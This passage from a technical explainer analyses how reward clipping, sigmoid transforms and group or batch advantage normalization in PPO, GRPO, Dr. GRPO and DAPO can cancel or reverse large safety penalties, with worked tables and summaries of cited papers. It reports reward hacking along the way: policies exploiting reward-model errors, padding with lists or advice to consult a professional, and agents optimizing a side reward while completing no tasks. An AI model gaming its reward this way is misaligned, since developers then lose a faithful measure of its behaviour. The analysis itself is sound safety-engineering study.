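where r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference model to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the chance that annotators would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of the same quantity:

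log σ(r − r_ref)

The log-sigmoid changes nearly as fast as the original score when that score is far below the reference, and it flattens toward zero when the score is above the reference. It therefore limits how much an excellent answer can gain but not how much a bad answer can lose.

The next table applies each transform to three negative scores and to the running example, with a reference score of 0. The last two columns give the average reward of each kind of answer after the transform.

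| Transform | −2 | −10 | −1000 | Safe kind | Risky kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −10 | −1000 | 0.5 | −9.01 |
| Hard clip to [−5, 5] | −2 | −5 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Log-sigmoid | −2.1 | −10 | −1000 | −0.47 | −10.3 |

The clip and the sigmoid both reverse the preference for the safe answer. The log-sigmoid keeps it and lowers the break-even penalty from 49 to about 16, because it compresses the difference between the harmless risky answer and the safe one. The sigmoid can also keep the preference if the reference score is below about −3.1, because both of these answers then lie on the flat upper part of the curve, where taking the risk gains almost nothing. But a violation scored at −1000 would still count almost the same as one scored at −10.

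Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a probability. They call an answer "good" if annotators would prefer it to the reference answer, and they want the trained model to answer as the original model would if only its good answers were kept. With the usual KL penalty, the reward that achieves this is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Raw scores produce much stronger shifts among answers that are already good. If one answer beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent, training on raw scores with a KL coefficient of 1 multiplies the second's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01.

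The same derivation justifies adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two judgments are independent, the sum is the log-probability that an answer is good in both respects. An answer that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both measures therefore scores higher than one that beats it 99 per cent of the time on one and 45 per cent on the other, even though their raw scores add up to the same total.

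### The evidence for bounded rewards

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, varying the strength of the KL penalty. The reference for harmlessness was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on the prompt. At every distance from the original model, models trained on transformed scores won more comparisons than models trained on raw scores, according to two automatic judges. They also produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores, and relied less on tricks that raised their reward scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

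The choice of reference matters a great deal. The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than raw scores. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because each prompt's scores include an undetermined constant, so a fixed bend in the curve falls in an arbitrary place.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for bounding rewards. The first is that very high scores no longer track quality, so a policy that pursues them exploits the reward model's mistakes (*reward hacking*). In their data, the reward model's predicted preference for an answer matched a stronger model's judgments up to about 0.8. The second is that large rewards make training unstable. PPO uses a network called the *critic* to predict rewards and set the baseline, and it learns from squared errors, which a few extreme rewards can dominate.

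They compared several methods by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. After one epoch, a language model judged each trained model against the model before reinforcement learning, with a correction for answer length. An unchanged model would win 50 per cent of the comparisons.

| Treatment of the scores | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
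| Clip at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The clip failed completely even though it bounds the scores. One likely reason is that its bounds follow the running mean, so they rise with the inflated scores. The log-sigmoid ended below the starting point, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings. The two groups used different models and data, and Fu and colleagues used a single weak KL penalty, while Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths.

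The benefit of the sigmoid also depends on the algorithm and the model. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilize. Raw scores finished slightly ahead with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, at a win rate of about 84 per cent against 81 for the sigmoid. They acknowledge that the sigmoid does little for a run's best checkpoint and mainly keeps later checkpoints from deteriorating.

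Neither group added a large fixed penalty, so neither measured what its transform does to one. Most of this evidence supports limiting high scores. When Fu and colleagues varied the bound directly, they set only an upper limit, for example 5, and found that lowering it reduced reward hacking. Their argument about the critic also applies to very low rewards, but they found low scores relatively safe to optimize. A developer could therefore cap high scores and leave the penalty unchanged. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) caps normalized rewards at 1 for image generators, sets no lower limit, and reports stable training.

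### How tight a clip can be

In the running example, a floor has the same effect as a smaller penalty, so any floor above the break-even point of −49 reverses the preference.

| Floor | Average reward of the risky kind | Kind that training favors |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | Risky |
| −5 | 0.94 | Risky |
| −10 | 0.89 | Risky |
| −49 | 0.50 | Neither |
| −100 | −0.01 | Safe |
| −1000 | −9.01 | Safe |

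With a floor of −5, a developer who raises the penalty from 1000 to a million changes nothing.

The KL penalty magnifies the reversal. In the best policy under the objective from the first section, the odds of a risky answer are those of the reference model multiplied by

exp((average risky reward − average safe reward) / β)

TRL sets β to 0.05 by default. With the floor at −5, the difference is 0.44, so the odds rise by a factor of about 6,600. Without the floor, the penalty would divide the odds by about 10^83.

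Even a loose floor makes training steadier. The variance of the reward for risky answers is about 9,900 with the full penalty, 25 with a floor of −49, and 0.36 with a floor of −5. In this example, a floor of −100 removes about 99 per cent of the variance and still deters risky answers by a comfortable margin. But to choose a floor, the developer has to know roughly how often risky answers turn into violations. If only one in a thousand did, even a floor of −100 would cut off far too much of the penalty to deter them.

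A floor that moves with the data can fail after it has worked for a while. Suppose scores are clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean, as in Fu and colleagues' comparison, and half of all answers are risky. The mean is −4.3 and the standard deviation about 71, so the floor is near −75. That is low enough to deter risky answers, so training makes them rarer. Violations become rarer too, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises the floor. The floor reaches −49 when about 22 per cent of answers are risky. If the share falls further, the floor is too high to deter and training pushes the share back up, so it would settle near 22 per cent. With a clip at five standard deviations, it would settle near 1 per cent.

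Dividing every reward by 1000 first brings the safety penalty into the range from −1 to 1, so it is not clipped. This preserves the ranking but shrinks the average difference between the two kinds of answer from 9.51 to about 0.01. The KL penalty then outweighs this difference unless the trainer also reduces β. At β = 0.05, the best policy lowers the odds of the risky answer by only 17 per cent. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum has a similar effect, because a single reward of −1000 sets the minimum and compresses all ordinary scores into a narrow range near 1.

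### Adding the penalty before or after the clip

Two pipelines with the same components can treat the penalty very differently. Let s be the reward model's score and let v be 1 for a detected violation and 0 otherwise. If the trainer subtracts the penalty first, the reward is

clip(s − 1000 · v)

and every violation ends up at the floor, along with merely poor answers. If the trainer clips first, the reward is

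clip(s) − 1000 · v

and the penalty reaches the next stage at full size. The clip still protects training from the reward model's extreme errors, which is usually why the trainer added it.

Clipping first also makes it possible to calculate a sufficient penalty in advance. Suppose that the clip confines ordinary scores to the range from a to b. In the worst case, every safe answer scores a and every risky answer scores b before the penalty. If a share q of risky answers are violations and the detector catches all of them, the penalty P deters whenever

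P > (b − a) / q

If ordinary scores range from −5 to 5 and the violation rate is 1 in 100, the penalty P must exceed 1000. Fu and colleagues' sigmoid limits ordinary scores to between 0 and 1, so at the same violation rate P must exceed only 100. Tightly bounding ordinary scores therefore reduces the penalty needed to enforce a prohibition, provided that the bound doesn't apply to the penalty itself.

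But the critic then has to learn from rare, very large errors, which Fu and colleagues' bounds were meant to prevent. PopArt was designed for targets of this kind, and GRPO avoids the problem because it has no critic. The order also matters for normalization. Llama 2's safety score replaces the helpfulness score before whitening, so whitening rescales both. Someone who subtracts a penalty after whitening has to choose its size in standard deviations. Even a penalty added last can shrink when the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages.

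## Normalizing advantages across a batch

Most trainers turn rewards into advantages by normalizing them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does this within the *group* of answers to one prompt, often eight. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Other trainers take the mean and standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts. Either way, dividing by the standard deviation limits how negative a single answer's advantage can be. The limit depends on the number of answers in the calculation, not on the size of the penalty.

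### Why eight answers cap the penalty at 2.65

Take N rewards with standard deviation σ, and let d_i be the distance of reward i from their mean. The distances sum to zero and their squares sum to Nσ². The violation's distance d_1 is therefore minus the sum of the other N − 1 distances. The square of a sum of N − 1 numbers is at most N − 1 times the sum of their squares, so

d_1² ≤ (N − 1) · (Nσ² − d_1²), which gives |d_1| / σ ≤ √(N − 1)

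This result is known as Samuelson's inequality. The limit is 2.65 for eight answers, 3.87 for 16, and 32 for 1,024. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1 instead of N and lowers the limit for eight answers to 2.47.

Suppose seven answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An eighth would receive 1, but it is a violation, so the safety penalty P reduces its reward to 1 − P.

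| Penalty P | Advantage of the violation | Advantage of the 0.9 answer | Advantage of the 0.2 answer | Gap between these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.45 | +1.05 | −1.75 | 2.80 |
| 2 | −2.46 | +0.91 | −0.33 | 1.24 |
| 10 | −2.64 | +0.48 | +0.26 | 0.22 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.39 | +0.37 | 0.02 |
| 1000 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 | 0.002 |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 1000 increases the magnitude of the violating answer's normalized advantage by less than 8 per cent. It also removes nearly all the differences between the advantages of the other seven answers, so the worst of them is reinforced almost as strongly as the best.

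In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that as one reward in a group of N moves toward minus infinity, its advantage approaches −√(N − 1), every other advantage approaches 1/√(N − 1), and the differences among the others vanish. They also altered saved reward-model scores from a 4-billion-parameter model, in groups of 16. Moving one score by 16 standard deviations reduced the contrast among the remaining answers to 3.5 per cent of its original size.

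The violation still gets a large negative advantage whenever it is sampled, which may be all the developer needs if the model can tell from the text that an answer is a violation. But the advantage no longer reflects severity. A rude reply with a penalty of 10 and a lethal instruction with a penalty of 1000 get almost the same advantage if each is the only violation in its group. If both appear in the same group, the rude reply gets about +0.35, nearly as much as the harmless answers, because the lethal instruction pulls the group's mean reward far below that of the rude reply.

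### Protecting the other answers

Li, Tian and colleagues show that it isn't enough to measure distances from a center that one extreme reward can't move far, such as the median. As long as all answers share one divisor, either the violation's advantage grows without limit or the other advantages shrink to zero.

*CARE What Fails* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, mentions a variant that takes the first route. It replaces the mean with a trimmed mean, which excludes the extremes, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. With P = 1000 in the example above, and one value trimmed at each end, the violation gets an advantage of about −5,000 and the gap between the best and worst of the others is 3.5. This preserves the large penalty, but also the instability that normalization was supposed to prevent. The variant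 also fails when more than half of the rewards are equal, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the denominator contains only the tiny constant that trainers add to avoid dividing by zero.

Li, Tian and colleagues instead bend each distance u before normalizing:

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small distances from the center stay almost the same, and none can exceed κ. In a test on saved scores, this raised the remaining contrast from 3.5 to 52 per cent. The method makes sense if extreme rewards are mostly errors, which is its intended use. For a deliberate penalty, it has the same drawback as a clip. With κ = 1, as in that test, a violation counts as at most 1 below the center.

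### How the division reverses the lesson

Suppose that in the running example, with its rewards of 0.5, 1 and −1000, every group contains four safe and four risky answers.

About 96 per cent of groups contain no violation. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation 0.25, so each risky answer gets +1 and each safe answer −1. Almost all the other groups contain one violation. There the standard deviation is about 331, the violation gets −2.65, and the other seven answers get +0.38 each. The four risky answers in such a group average −0.38. Over all groups, the average advantage of a risky answer is

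0.961 · 1 − 0.039 · 0.38 ≈ +0.95

although its expected reward is −9.01. Training makes the risky kind more probable, and no increase in the penalty changes that.

This happens because each group is divided by its own standard deviation, σ, which gives it a weight of 1/σ. A group without a violation therefore counts about 1,300 times as much as a group with one. A larger penalty raises σ for its own group in proportion, so dividing by σ cancels the increase. With this mix of answers, even an unlimited penalty discourages risky answers only if about one in four of them is a violation.

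*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If a risky answer beats a safe one 99 times in 100, training therefore favors the risky answer, however large the penalty in the remaining case. A reward model trained on comparisons that record only the winner has the same problem, because it gets the same information.

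In larger groups the distortion is more complicated. The paper calculated the policy that training should settle on when a diversity bonus keeps two answers in use, and found that normalization shifted the balance between them by up to 0.19. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with groups of four and eight came within 0.01 of the predicted balance. Normalization can therefore change the final policy as well as the speed of training.

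### Centering without dividing

Subtracting the mean doesn't cause the reversal. With centering alone, the average advantage of a risky answer in the example is

(−9.01 − 0.5) / 2 ≈ −4.76

and that of a safe answer is +4.76. The sign is right because centering amounts to using an ordinary baseline. For any group of N,

r_i − mean of all = ((N − 1)/N) · (r_i − mean of the others)

and the mean of the others doesn't depend on answer i. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes this point in comparing three popular algorithms. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is the one that leaves the division out. In the paper's analysis, the division changes the training objective and the centering only rescales the update.

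The drawback is that the updates are noisy. In the 96 groups out of 100 without a violation, risky answers still get an advantage of +0.25 each. The correction comes from the other four groups, where the violation gets about −876 and every other answer gets about +125, including the three risky ones that happened to do no damage. A developer can divide all advantages by a fixed number, such as 100, to keep the updates manageable without changing any signs. This makes ordinary differences in quality small in every group, whereas GRPO shrinks them only in groups with a violation.

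Centering also biases the advantages if the trainer discards groups in which all rewards are equal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, in the remaining groups, the estimated advantage of a correct answer is too low on very hard prompts and too high on very easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

### How large a pool has to be

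The reversal happens because most groups contain no violation. If the trainer computes the standard deviation over a larger pool, more of the pools contain one, and the harmless risky answers in them share its large divisor. For pools that are half safe and half risky, the same calculation gives these results:

| Answers in the pool | Chance that it contains a violation | Average advantage of a risky answer |
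|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | +0.95 |
| 64 | 28% | +0.69 |
| 256 | 72% | +0.22 |
| 512 | 92% | +0.01 |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | −0.06 |

Even a 92 per cent chance that a pool contains a violation isn't quite enough, because the few pools without one have a divisor of 0.25, while the others have divisors of 40 or more.

A batch size of 1,024 answers is realistic, but real batches mix many kinds of prompt. If only one prompt in ten offers the risky choice, a batch contains about 50 risky answers, and only 40 per cent of these batches include a violation.

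Training can also cause this shortage by making risky answers rarer. More pools then contain no violation, and at some point the average advantage of risky answers becomes positive again. With 1,024 answers, all to prompts that offer the choice, this happens when about a quarter of them are risky. Training would settle near that share, much as it did with the moving floor in the previous section. This does not happen when rewards are centered and divided by a fixed number.

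### Small penalties at full size

An answer's advantage reaches the limit of √(N − 1) in magnitude exactly when all the other rewards are equal. So if seven answers earn 0.5 and the eighth earns 0.499, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, just as it would with a penalty of 1000. A slight penalty for style may therefore dominate training wherever the main reward is tied.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied what this does to agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based world called ALFWorld. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next, with a coefficient λ of 0.1, as a hint for agents that rarely succeeded. When all attempts in a group fail, only this hint differs between them. If s_i is the unscaled hint for attempt i, the normalized advantage is

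λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s)

and λ cancels. Coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 produced advantages of about the same size, between 7 and 9, and every one of these agents collapsed. The agents came to predict their observations perfectly and to complete no tasks at all. A larger model didn't help, nor did larger groups.

Advantages that large would be impossible if the software normalized across only four values, one per attempt, because dividing by the sample standard deviation would limit them to 1.5. But the software pooled every step of every attempt, up to 200 values, which raises the limit to about 14.

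Removing only the division raised the success rate from almost zero to 51.6 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for agents trained with ordinary GRPO and no hint. Keeping the division but dropping groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, though success reached only 39.6 per cent. Removing the division after an agent had collapsed did not reverse the collapse. The paper is a single-author preprint, and many of its comparisons rest on one training run each, but the algebra doesn't depend on the experiments.

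Normalization also cancels the size of the agents' 0.1 penalty for invalid actions when that penalty causes most of the variation in a group. An inflated penalty does not always cause a collapse, since the comparison runs that used normalization and did not collapse all had the same penalty. But a developer can't keep a penalty's effect small by giving it a small coefficient.

Length penalties cause similar trouble. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found that penalizing wrong answers in proportion to their length destabilized GRPO. When two wrong answers differ slightly in length, their normalized advantages are always −1 and +1, so the change in advantage per unit of reward grows without limit as the difference shrinks. That is enough to make training optimize for trivial differences. The paper states that the advantage itself grows without limit, but Samuelson's inequality rules this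 out. The paper found a penalty with only two possible values to be stable.

When nearly all answers in a group are correct, normalization can penalize good ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of 15 correct answers out of 16. Advantages in a group must sum to zero, so the length penalty may give a correct answer of above-average length a negative advantage. The paper sets the penalty coefficient so that a top-scoring answer of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero.

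Dropping tied groups partly solved the problem in Wang's experiments, but its effect depends on which score the trainer checks for ties. If the trainer checks the total score, a small extra term breaks the tie in a group where every response failed, and the trainer may keep that group. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines this risk in an implementation that lets users choose the score.

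### Baselines that the trainer learns

PPO usually has no group to compare with, so the trainer measures the advantage against the critic's prediction. In the running example, with both kinds of answer equally likely, a well-trained critic predicts

0.5 · (−9.01) + 0.5 · 0.5 ≈ −4.26

before the model has committed itself. After the first words of a risky answer the prediction falls to −9.01, and after those of a safe answer it rises to 0.5. If the trainer scores each token by the change in prediction that follows it, the choice of the risky kind gets −4.76 every time, whether or not the answer later does damage. The critic has spread the rare penalty over all the risky answers. Every batch with both kinds then ranks them correctly, so no batch's divisor can reverse the order.

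This works only if the critic has learned to predict −9.01 after a risky start. A critic that has never seen a violation predicts 1, so training encourages risky starts. PPO can also compute advantages from the final reward instead of the critic's intermediate predictions. A harmless risky answer then gets an advantage of 1 + 4.26 = +5.26, and a safe one gets +4.76. Batches without a violation therefore favor risky answers again, and dividing by each batch's standard deviation can cause the same reversal as in GRPO.

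A baseline shifts the rewards for both kinds of answer equally, so it doesn't shrink the penalty. But it includes any penalty the policy regularly receives. If the policy almost always chooses the risky kind, the baseline's prediction settles near −9.01, and a risky answer that does no damage gets an advantage of about +10. If the policy committed a violation every time, each violation would get an advantage of zero, as it would in a group of identical rewards.

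### A divisor with a memory

Some trainers divide rewards, or the sums of later rewards known as returns, by a running standard deviation, as PopArt does. For a language model that earns one reward per answer, the two are the same. A common rule for the running variance is

new variance = (1 − β) · old variance + β(1 − β) · (r − running mean)²

where β is now the weight of the newest sample. Suppose β is 0.001 and the standard deviation has settled at 0.25. A reward of −1000 raises it to about 32 at once, so only about −32 is left of the penalty, the same limit as in PopArt.

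The divisor stays high after the violation. A reward difference of 0.5 between two ordinary answers counted as 2 before the violation and counts as 0.016 just after it. The standard deviation halves about every 1,400 samples, and after about 9,700 ordinary rewards the violation contributes no more to it than they do.

This slow recovery weakens ordinary learning for a while, but it keeps the prohibition effective because harmless risky answers are now scaled by nearly the same divisor as violations. If half of all answers are risky, a violation arrives about every 200 samples and the divisor stays near 70. Each violation raises the divisor by about 9 per cent, so a penalty of 1000 has the influence of a penalty of about 900, far more than the 49 needed. If the wait between violations becomes much longer than the running scale's memory, the divisor shrinks between them and the reversal can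 return. A developer who wants to keep a running scale should therefore choose β based on the expected wait between violations.

### What trainers gain and lose by dividing

In experiments, whether dividing by the standard deviation helps depends on the kind of reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, in batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each. On easy problems, nearly all answers soon earned the same reward, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it made the updates too large. Omitting the division made training more stable and the models more accurate. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference.

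They then subtracted each group's mean and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the whole batch's. The batch standard deviation worked better at both model sizes, which they attribute to smaller and steadier updates. In the running example, combining the group mean with the batch standard deviation gives the same averages as the table of pool sizes, if each group is half safe and half risky. This combination would help a prohibition only when batches nearly always contain violations.

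Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat a reward as the true quality of an answer plus an error. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt's rewards the same spread, so when the answers are about equally good, it mostly amplifies the errors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised plain GRPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent, and its win rate on creative writing prompts from another benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent. The answers also became slightly more varied. On mathematics, with a reliable reward of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without the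 division when scores are graded.

Normalization can also help. Li, Zhang and colleagues expect it to when rewards are reliable, because the division then makes small but meaningful differences easier to learn. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, where they trained models to recommend films, books and music from Reddit threads. They rewarded each title in a list with 1 if a person had suggested it and 0 otherwise. When each list was scored against one person's suggestions, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave better results than dividing by the batch's in six of ten combinations of model and dataset. Most differences in either direction were under half a percentage point.

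Dividing by the group's standard deviation works well for rewards of 0 and 1 because the standard deviation can't vary much. In a group of eight with mixed results, it lies between 0.33 and 0.5. With fractional rewards, it can be much smaller. If a title's reward is the share of 40 people who named it, a title named by one person can get the same advantage in one group as a title named by all 40 gets in another. One run with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another model trained well on them once the trainers controlled the length of its lists. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore regard the 40-fold inflation as a worst case.

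None of these experiments included a rare and very large penalty. Normalization looks best when rewards are 0 or 1, where their size carries no extra information, so these results don't support normalizing rewards when a large penalty is meant to outweigh a frequent small gain.

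## Groups in which every sample, or none, is a violation

Suppose that the trainer scores answers only on whether they are violations, with −P for a violation and 0 for any other answer. In a group of G answers with k violations, the mean reward is −Pk/G and the standard deviation is P·√(k(G − k))/G. Under GRPO, each violation then has the advantage

−√((G − k)/k)

and each of the other answers has +√(k/(G − k)). The penalty P cancels, so a penalty of 1000 trains the model exactly as a penalty of 1 does. Only the number of violations in the group matters.

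| Violations among eight answers | Advantage of each violation | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

When only one of eight answers is a violation, it gets the most negative advantage that normalization allows in a group of that size. Each violation's advantage moves closer to zero as violations become more common, and it reaches zero when all eight answers are violations. Training on a prompt therefore does nothing to stop a coding assistant that wipes the user's directory every time it gets that prompt.

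Scoring only violations removes the reversal described in the previous section. In the running example, harmless risky answers no longer earn more than safe ones, so in a group without a violation all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. With four safe and four risky answers per group, as before, only the 4 per cent of groups with a violation affect training. Over all groups, the average advantage of risky answers is −0.015, compared with +0.95 when the reward also counted convenience. Training now discourages risky answers, though very slowly, and the model needs a separate reward to learn to be useful.

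### How often groups are silent

A group whose rewards are all equal is *silent*, because all its advantages are zero. If each answer to a prompt is a violation with probability q, independently of the others, a group of G answers is silent with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

The second column below shows this for groups of eight. The third column, q^7, is the chance that a sampled violation gets no training signal because the other seven samples in its group are also violations.

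| Violation rate | Groups that contain both kinds | Violations that get no push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 1% | 7.7% | almost none |
| 10% | 57% | almost none |
| 50% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 57% | 48% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 99.3% |

Groups in which every sample, or none, is a violation are equally common at violation rates of 1 and 99 per cent, but they do much more harm at 99. At 1 per cent, nearly every violation has safe answers in its group and gets an advantage close to −2.65, and the groups without a violation only waste computation. At 99 per cent, most violations go uncorrected because their groups contain no safe answers.

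Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight are silent, meaning that every attempt gets the same reward, when a model succeeds in fewer than 8.3 per cent of its attempts. By symmetry, the same is true above 91.7 per cent. Real prompts often have success rates in these ranges. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates how often groups would be silent on 215,608 mathematics problems, using the recorded success rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each. It finds that 44 per cent of the problems would give a silent group with groups of eight, and 17 per cent with groups of 64. On 11 per cent of the problems, the model succeeded in all or none of its attempts, so no group of any size drawn from those attempts would contain both a success and a failure.

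A prompt can also stop providing a reward signal during training, because all its samples come to receive the same reward. Aphale and Liu trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions, for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, and then applied GRPO with groups of eight. The longest-trained version began with the highest success rate, 18.7 per cent against 15.1 for the shortest-trained one, but its answers varied less. In the run they describe in detail, its success rate on single attempts fell to 2 per cent by step 200. At that rate, about 85 per cent of groups contain no correct answer and so provide no reward signal. Its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts peaked at 48 per cent during GRPO, while the shortest-trained version reached 81 per cent.

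Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing fixed the failing version. A larger coding model that started with success rates of 35 to 41 per cent did not have this problem. Silent groups can explain why the small model failed to recover, but they explain its initial decline less well, because their rewards don't move the model in any direction. Aphale and Liu attribute part of the decline to leftover momentum in the optimizer and to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

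### One number behind three algorithms

With yes-or-no rewards, the whole update from a group has a simple form. The advantages of the violations add up to −√(k(G − k)), and those of the other answers add up to the same number with a plus sign. Averaged over the G answers, the update is therefore

σ · (mean direction of the safe answers − mean direction of the violations)

where σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and an answer's direction is the change in the weights that makes it more probable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calls this the group-standard-deviation identity, because σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when these are 0 and 1. It holds exactly for any group size and any network, for the first update after sampling and with the KL penalty left aside.

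The identity shows that a group with seven violations and one safe answer produces as large an update as a group with one violation. Each of the seven violations gets only a small negative advantage, but the safe answer gets an advantage of +2.65. The update falls to zero only when every sample, or none, is a violation.

Three common algorithms differ in how they use σ. GRPO's update is proportional to σ, and that of Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, is proportional to σ². Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO) keeps the division but discards silent groups and samples new ones until the batch is full, a step called *dynamic sampling*. The paper works with rewards of 0 and 1. With a penalty of P, the size of the update becomes:

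| Algorithm | Multiplier of the update | One violation in eight | Four in eight | Eight in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | σ | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | P · σ² | 0.11 · P | 0.25 · P | 0 |
| DAPO | σ, with silent groups replaced | 0.33 | 0.5 | group discarded |

Only Dr. GRPO keeps the size of the penalty. In the toy case from the first section, where a single number determines the probability q of the bad output, the expected push without normalization was −P·q·(1 − q). Dr. GRPO keeps (G − 1)/G of this, or seven eighths for groups of eight. Under GRPO, the expected push for small q is about −√(G − 1)·q, whatever the size of P.

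GRPO has an advantage when all rewards are 0 or 1, because σ² is smaller than σ and shrinks faster as a group becomes lopsided. The paper simulated 6,000 prompts without a language model, giving each prompt a one-number policy of this kind and training it for 150 steps on groups of eight answers. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88, though a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap. DAPO learned fastest, but it required sampling 3.5 times as many answers.

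When violations are rare, dynamic sampling discards most groups. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, the trainer has to sample about 13 groups to keep one, and at 0.1 per cent about 125. Dynamic sampling also drops groups in which every answer is a violation. These groups would not have affected the update anyway, but their replacements come from prompts on which the model already behaves better. A developer who uses dynamic sampling should record the prompts behind the discarded all-violating groups, because those are the prompts on which the model breaks the prohibition most often.

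### Training reasoning models to refuse

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained on harmful requests and scored each answer as safe or unsafe. All eight answers were unsafe in about half of the groups. On difficult requests, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high throughout training, and the unsafe answers became more varied in meaning.

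The paper's first theorem gives the formula for silent groups, in which every sample, or none, is a violation. Training tends to make a model more consistent, so its answers to a given prompt become mostly safe or mostly unsafe, and mixed groups become rare. If nearly all answers are already safe, the model has little left to learn, but if nearly all are unsafe, GRPO provides little signal to correct them.

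The second theorem concerns the growing variety. Some trainers add an *entropy bonus* to the objective, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many answers. In a silent group, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act. Suppose that every answer within the policy's reach is unsafe. Chen and colleagues write the two remaining terms as a function of the probabilities and solve for its maximum, which is

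π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

π_ref is the reference model, and λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Because α is less than 1, the new distribution is flatter than the old one. Both weights were 1 in training, so α is ½. An unsafe answer that was 100 times as likely as another therefore becomes only 10 times as likely.

This result assumes that the set of reachable answers contains no safe ones. If it included some improbable safe answers, flattening could raise their probability too. Without an entropy bonus, α = 1 and the effect should not occur.

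The remedy, Beacon, has four parts:

- **Filtering.** The trainer pairs the answer with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps.
- **Safe reference answers.** For every harmful prompt, an extra term in the objective raises the probability of a prepared safe answer, including its reasoning. This term works even when the group is silent.
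- **Separate rewards.** On harmful prompts, only the safety score counts. On harmless ones, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty, so a needless refusal can't earn much.
- **A KL penalty on harmless prompts.** This extra penalty keeps the model's ordinary behavior close to what it was.

Chen and colleagues tested Beacon on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their main measure averages the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of refusals of harmless requests on a fourth, XSTest. Beacon lowered this average by between 17.7 and 32.8 percentage points compared with the untrained models. On Qwen3-8B, the results were:

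| Training method | Average safety error |
|---|---|
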